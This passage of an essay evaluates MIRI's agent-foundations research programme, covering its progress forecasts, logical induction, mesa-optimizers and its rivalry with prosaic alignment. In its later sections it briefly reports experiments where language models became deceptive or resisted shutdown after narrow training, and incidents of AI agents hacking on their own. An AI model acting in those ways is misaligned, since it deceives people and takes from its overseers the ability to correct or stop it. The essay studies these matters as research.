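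If agent foundations is *necessary* at any speed, people cannot align superintelligence without clearing up these confusions, even with many years of testing, ordinary research and help from AI. Many of the field's critics think people could align it that way, so the claim is substantive. Yudkowsky seems to accept something close to it. One critic understands him to believe that humanity would fail even if it paused for ten years with human-level AI to help with alignment.

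The claim of necessity would be ad hoc in the second sense if supporters adopted it to rescue the research and its new predictions then failed. Its central prediction is about superintelligence, so nobody can test it yet. Soares called it an "inconvenient property" of his own model that he expects sceptics to remain sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence has already appeared. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He did not specify those levels, but hoped to recognise them when he saw them.

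Neither claim is clearly ad hoc in the third sense, because both fit MIRI's earlier plan. Researchers looking for concepts they would lack even with unlimited computing power can reasonably expect those concepts to be useful later, and may suspect that nobody can do without them.

Supporters are most vulnerable to Lakatos's criticism if they call the research necessary when asking for priority, but only useful when a critic argues that takeoff will be slow. This answers the objection by giving up the content that made the claim worth disputing. They could avoid this by saying how likely they think it is that people will need the research in a fast takeoff and in a slow one. The supporter who wrote about zero-shot reasoning came close to doing so in 2018.

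## What did the deconfusion case lead people to expect, and what happened?

Besides its claim about superintelligence, the deconfusion case includes the claim that people who work directly on the confusion can reduce it soon enough to help. People can already check this second claim. MIRI put most of its staff and money behind it, and for some years published forecasts of its own progress.

### Forecasts and scores

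*MIRI's 2018 research plans and predictions (2018)* lists the forecasts, which use a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"). Soares made them until Garrabrant took over in 2018, and the two of them scored the results. In the table, the first number is the forecast and the second is the score.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (forecast only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3 |
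| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Tolerance of human error | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Specifying human values | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Eight of the fifteen scored forecasts were exactly right, and five were wrong by two points or more. Overall, MIRI didn't promise too much, since the scores total 40 and the forecasts 36. But the last two areas, which are the closest to making an AI do what people want, averaged 1.3 over the three years, while the other three averaged 3.6. A supporter could answer that people have to understand reasoning and decisions before they can make progress on values, which may be true, but it means that the good scores came from the work furthest from any use.

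In 2018 MIRI merged the last three areas, apart from a few problems, into one called "robust delegation". For this merged area, the 2016 forecast was 3 and the score was 4. As MIRI itself pointed out, that small difference combined errors in opposite directions, because Soares had expected much less progress than he got on trusting successors and more than he got on the other two.

The scores are limited because the researchers graded their own work, and each year's score mostly reflects that year's best result. The scores also leave out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, which by 2018 included the work its leaders were most excited about.

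### The new directions

That work was the software research MIRI had begun in 2017. Its staff wrote programs to test their intuitions and looked for an alternative to gradient descent. In the 2018 update, MIRI said it could now make progress with good engineers, whereas before it had needed a rare kind of mathematician. "None of us expect this research to die soon", Soares wrote, and some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually give them a way to approach every basic alignment problem. They thought it "very possible" that they would resolve enough confusion before anyone built advanced AI.

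The 2014 agenda contained no such commitments, and someone who rejected the deconfusion case would have expected those in the 2018 update to fail. This makes them the closest thing in the update to a novel prediction that people could check within a few years.

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) acknowledged "less concrete progress than we expected". In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the search for foundations that did not rely on gradient descent had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Lack of money is unlikely to explain this, since MIRI's spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although some of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

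Soares could not say whether the team had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, just as the astronomer whose planet strays cannot tell which of his assumptions is at fault. If the team had done the work badly, the deconfusion case could survive intact. If the subject was too hard, the case would lose one of its premises, that researchers could reduce the confusion in time. But someone who had donated in 2018 because of what MIRI hoped to achieve could reasonably count the outcome as a failed prediction under any of the three explanations.

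MIRI added that the failure had not made it less pessimistic about other people's approaches, and that its next plans were "not likely to resemble" the ones popular elsewhere. It is consistent to think that every approach is bad, but when one project fails, its rivals usually look at least somewhat better by comparison.

A defender can fairly say that the older mathematics did not fail when the software project did. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as something to derive rather than assume. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false. But Soares had told readers in 2018 that if the older results did not excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. He had offered one case for both, so the software project's failure does count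 against that case, though mostly against the hope of quick progress.

### What logical induction cleared up

In 2018 Soares also listed past successes as evidence that MIRI was good at this kind of research. The first, today's understanding that AI accidents matter, was largely a matter of persuading people. Others, such as the Löbian obstacle, are clear statements of problems. *Logical induction* is the best example of an answer, and the question it addresses was in the 2014 agenda.

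Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every logical conclusion. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether some very distant digit of pi is a 7, so under the theory the probability must be 1 or 0. Someone who says 10 per cent because she hasn't worked out the digit is breaking the rules, and a bettor who knows the digit can take her money without risk. Yet 10 per cent is plainly a better answer than 40, and the theory cannot explain why.

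In 2016 Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor and two colleagues proposed a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. They imagined a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true, so a price of 10 cents means the reasoner gives the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true. Every day a theorem prover settles a few more claims and the reasoner sets new prices. Each trader is an efficient computer program, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

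Suppose the reasoner keeps charging 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is a 7. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader that sells one share for each digit makes an average of 5 cents per share. After 10,000 sales it is about $500 ahead, and its winnings keep growing. A logical inductor must therefore move its prices towards 10 cents. At that price, a trader can make unlimited money only if it has a quick way to tell which digits are 7s. If one exists, the reasoner has to learn it too.

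The reasoner can also learn to price claims accurately before they are proved. Suppose a fast program lists an endless series of provable claims, each taking far longer to prove than the last. If their prices stayed well below a dollar, a trader could profit by buying every claim, so the reasoner must learn to price them near a dollar as they appear.

Garrabrant and his colleagues described a program for a logical inductor, which showed that one can exist. The program combines all the efficient traders into a single trader, with a limit on how much each can lose, and every day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. It is much too slow to use, and the theorems mostly describe what happens eventually, with no bound on how long that takes.

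The old rule failed because it required protection against every possible bettor, including one who knows all of mathematics, whereas the new rule requires protection only against bettors whose time, like the reasoner's, is limited. This does look like the removal of a confusion, and the evidence is in one respect better than MIRI's description of it, because several properties that researchers had wanted follow from this one condition. The reasoner is well calibrated, notices patterns before it can prove them and has sensible beliefs about its own future beliefs. These results follow much as Mercury's orbit followed from Einstein's theory, without a number chosen to fit it. Soares claimed only that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" in mathematics. He thought this relevant to AI because AI systems might reason about mathematics in a similar way.

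*Functional decision theory*, another item on the list, is harder to assess. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program that considers only what its choice will cause betrays its twin. A program that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were fixing the output of the procedure they share, so it cooperates. Applying the theory in general requires saying what would follow if a procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives, even though a different output may be logically impossible. MIRI still listed such counterfactuals among its central open problems in 2018. The theory makes the question more precise, but nobody can prove that people who reject its answer in the twin case are mistaken.

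### Can earlier results support a later case?

These results came before MIRI described its work as deconfusion. Under use-novelty, they can still count as novel if nobody needed them to construct the hypothesis.

Soares and Fallenstein claimed in 2014 that mathematicians could make progress on logical uncertainty right away. Logical induction supports this claim because the result came two years later, in 2016. But MIRI's staff seem to have shaped the concept of deconfusion partly to describe results like logical induction, so it is no surprise that logical induction fits it. When Salamon explained why MIRI's efforts would seem inane without the concept, her first example was how excited everyone had been about logical induction, which had a moderate amount of mathematics and no engineering. The result is still good evidence that such research can succeed, since the theorem exists whatever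 the research is called, but it is not evidence that the people who build AI need the theorem.

Work that MIRI had promised but not yet published makes a better test. MIRI (2018) announced two forthcoming papers in its fundraising post that November and ranked them above its other recent results on agent foundations. One was by Soares, who believed he had solved the original version of the tiling problem. It does not seem to have appeared. The other, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors, came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It describes how training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, which could differ from the goal its trainers intended.

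The 2018 update already relied on the idea of mesa-optimisers, so the idea was not new evidence. But the deconfusion case also predicted that clearer concepts would spread outside MIRI, and this one did. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, lists "assume no mesaoptimisers" among the assumptions behind the standard way of training models to behave well. People who work on ordinary neural networks now know that they are making this assumption, though the concept doesn't give them a way to make sure it is true.

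### MIRI keeps the diagnosis and gives up the remedy

In 2022 a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares reported that both felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. According to this account, which neither had reviewed, they thought the work was producing results, but too slowly to matter before advanced AI arrived.

MIRI made this its official position in January 2024, when it said the whole alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had meanwhile become more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI for a very long time. Yudkowsky and Soares had also come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current intelligence. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people smarter first, and to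 leave the problem to those smarter people.

They still held that people are too confused to align a superintelligence, but they had dropped the premise that today's researchers could clear up the confusion in time. A critic might find this suspect because it treats failure only as evidence that the confusion is worse than anyone had realised. That criticism has some merit, but they also accepted the practical consequence and stopped doing the research themselves.

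MIRI's decision to part ways with its agent foundations team is more damaging to the case. MIRI (2024) said in its June newsletter that its leaders had first considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separately funded group. One reader asked why an institute that wanted a long pause would not sponsor research that made use of the pause. A staff member answered that the leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular. He still thought it good that the research existed, and MIRI was still sponsoring some other alignment work.

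This cannot be only a worry about time, because a pause would provide time. If these confusions must be cleared up and a pause might last for decades, somebody has to work on them during it. MIRI's leaders may have thought that smarter successors would do this work better, or that the money would do more good in politics. If they thought neither, they had lost confidence in this way of reducing the confusion.

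The team's members began working independently. In August 2024 Demski had been unemployed for a little over a month and had not secured funding. Supporters created a network to host several of the researchers, but it received only small grants.

### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

The research continued, and some of it returned to the old puzzles, such as the 2025 work by Demski and colleagues on trusting a successor. The same year Wentworth and David Lorell studied two reasoners who make the same predictions about the world but describe it with different underlying concepts, and proved conditions under which one reasoner's concepts must be translatable into the other's. When those conditions hold, the programmer who wants diamonds could count on her idea of a diamond having a counterpart in the machine's model, but she would still have to find that counterpart inside a real system.

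Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved, also in 2025, that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. An observer can recover the model from the agent's choices. Soares had said in 2018 that he did not know what it means for a system to reason about the real world, and their result is part of an answer. The proof applies only when the agent can observe its surroundings completely.

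It is unclear whether this last result belongs to the programme. In a 2026 discussion, a mathematician sympathetic to theory named several lines of research that struck her as real progress, including the study of many interacting agents and the use of causal diagrams to define an agent, though she said none was ready for use in actual AI systems. A defender of agent foundations replied that he would count at least those two as agent foundations. He may be right about the subject matter, but if supporters can decide which results belong to the field after seeing which ones turned out well, its record will look good whatever its own researchers achieve.

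An early contributor had found the main result behind one item on Soares's list, a proof that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He was blunter, writing in 2026 that he did not think agent foundations had much connection to the AIs people are building now. He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and said he was allergic to overselling it. This is one person's opinion, but he has no obvious reason to belittle his own work.

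Ngo takes almost the opposite view in *What just happened?* and gives the research a different purpose. MIRI had wanted to replace gradient descent, but Ngo wants theory to help align the neural networks that companies will build anyway. He thinks Christiano overlooked this possibility by treating building an AI and aligning it as successive steps. In practice, developers work on alignment throughout training, so a theory could affect a system that nobody designed from theory.

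This commits supporters to the claim, which they could previously avoid, that concepts developed for idealised agents will apply to trained networks. One critic in the 2026 discussion doubted this, suspecting that intelligence is too complicated for a theory like those of physics and that any such theory would need absurd simplifications. The defender answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, because a subject always looks messy to those who do not understand it. That is true, but subjects that really are messy look the same. Ngo's version is therefore a stronger claim than MIRI's and is at greater risk of being wrong, but it is too recent to have much of a record.

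### How the rival has done

Christiano expected that people might build general AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo, who is critical of the research strategy that went with this forecast, agrees that events have borne it out. But the deconfusion case also assumes that people can build general AI without understanding it, so the rise of large language models fits both Christiano's forecast and the deconfusion case, and doesn't favour either. It counts only against MIRI's hope of having a better-understood alternative ready first.

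Prosaic alignment has produced methods that work on real systems. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred answers from a model trained this way over answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that had only imitated good examples. Agent foundations has produced nothing comparable, but far fewer people have worked on it. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff do this kind of model training, with most of the industry paying for it.

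Arb Research lists what these methods assume, and someone who accepted the deconfusion case would expect trouble with nearly every item. Besides the absence of mesa-optimisers, the list includes the assumptions that models learn roughly human concepts, that deceiving people at the first attempt is hard, and that training a model to do what people want will also make it avoid what they don't want.

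Experiments have already challenged the last of these. When researchers trained language models on a single narrow kind of bad behaviour, some became deceptive or resisted being shut down, though nobody had trained or rewarded them for either. Soares had warned of roughly this when he wrote that training a system towards one target may give it another. But experimenters discovered the effect, and they went on to look for remedies, such as asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not generalise from it to other bad behaviour. Supporters of prosaic alignment can cite this as a case of trial and error working on systems too weak to be very dangerous, though neither side yet has comparable evidence about a superintelligence.

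In 2026 the two sides also disagreed about how to interpret several incidents of AI agents hacking on their own. The mathematician who liked the newer theoretical work had said that technical safety research had become surprisingly good. A critic found this bizarre given the incidents. The mathematician agreed that they showed something wrong with current AIs, and probably with how some companies are run, but did not accept that agent foundations was the only promising response.

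Ngo's more serious charge is that prosaic alignment also kept changing its reasons. Its original aim was to find ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and training on human feedback was meant to be the first step. He thinks the next step mostly never came. Researchers instead gave a series of reasons for building larger language models:

- Safety research needed models capable enough to discuss human values.
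- A model that could look things up online would be more honest.
- Language models were a safer route to general AI than reinforcement learning. (All three of the leading companies then added reinforcement learning to theirs.)
- Progress now would prevent an "overhang", in which unused computing power or easy improvements pile up and cause a sudden jump later.

The last argument works only if something else will limit progress later. Ngo complains of a "bottleneck of the gaps", meaning the limit is always whichever input safety researchers have not yet found a reason to speed up. He adds that if a software-only singularity is coming, those who sped up AI to use up spare computing power brought the singularity closer.

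By the standard used for MIRI, this looks worse, because people were doing much the same thing throughout, they gave several reasons for it, and their employers stood to make a great deal of money. But the doubts about the charge against MIRI apply here too. Different people at different companies gave these reasons, and by Ngo's own account Christiano opposed OpenAI's early push for larger models. Christiano has also argued that training on human feedback made little difference to ChatGPT's impact, which Ngo disputes. Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, favours agent foundations, and has withdrawn one of his accusations after new evidence.

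Prosaic alignment is well ahead of agent foundations in practical results, but it does not yet meet Lakatos's condition for replacing a rival. It has not shown that its methods will still work in a system more intelligent than the people checking it, which is what agent foundations was meant to show.

### How could anyone tell that people are less confused?

Soares acknowledged in 2018 that outsiders would have to judge deconfusion mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. MIRI's staff had their own ideas about which short-term achievements indicated progress, but those ideas are little use to a donor who doesn't share them. Scores from 1 to 5 are no more useful if only the researchers can award them, though outsiders can look for other signs.

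One test is whether a definition implies more than was written into it. Logical induction passes because its definition implies the desired properties without listing each one as a separate condition. Any logician can check this without an opinion about AI, but because the check doesn't involve AI, it can't show that the definition matters for safety.

Another sign is that people who disagree with MIRI adopt a concept and do something differently because of it. "Mesa-optimizer" has spread in this way. But confused ideas spread too, so its popularity alone is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if developers could name a training method they had changed, or a test they had added, that they would not have thought of without the concept.

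The hardest test would use predictions about trained networks. Before a company trains a new model, theorists and experimenters could each predict in which unfamiliar situations it will stop behaving well, and somebody else could score the predictions afterwards. If a theory of agency helps people align neural networks, the theorists should eventually predict better than the experimenters. If they did no better after several rounds, they could still maintain that their concepts apply only to more capable systems, as Soares's sharp left turn would suggest. They would then need to specify how capable a system must be before anyone builds one that meets that threshold.
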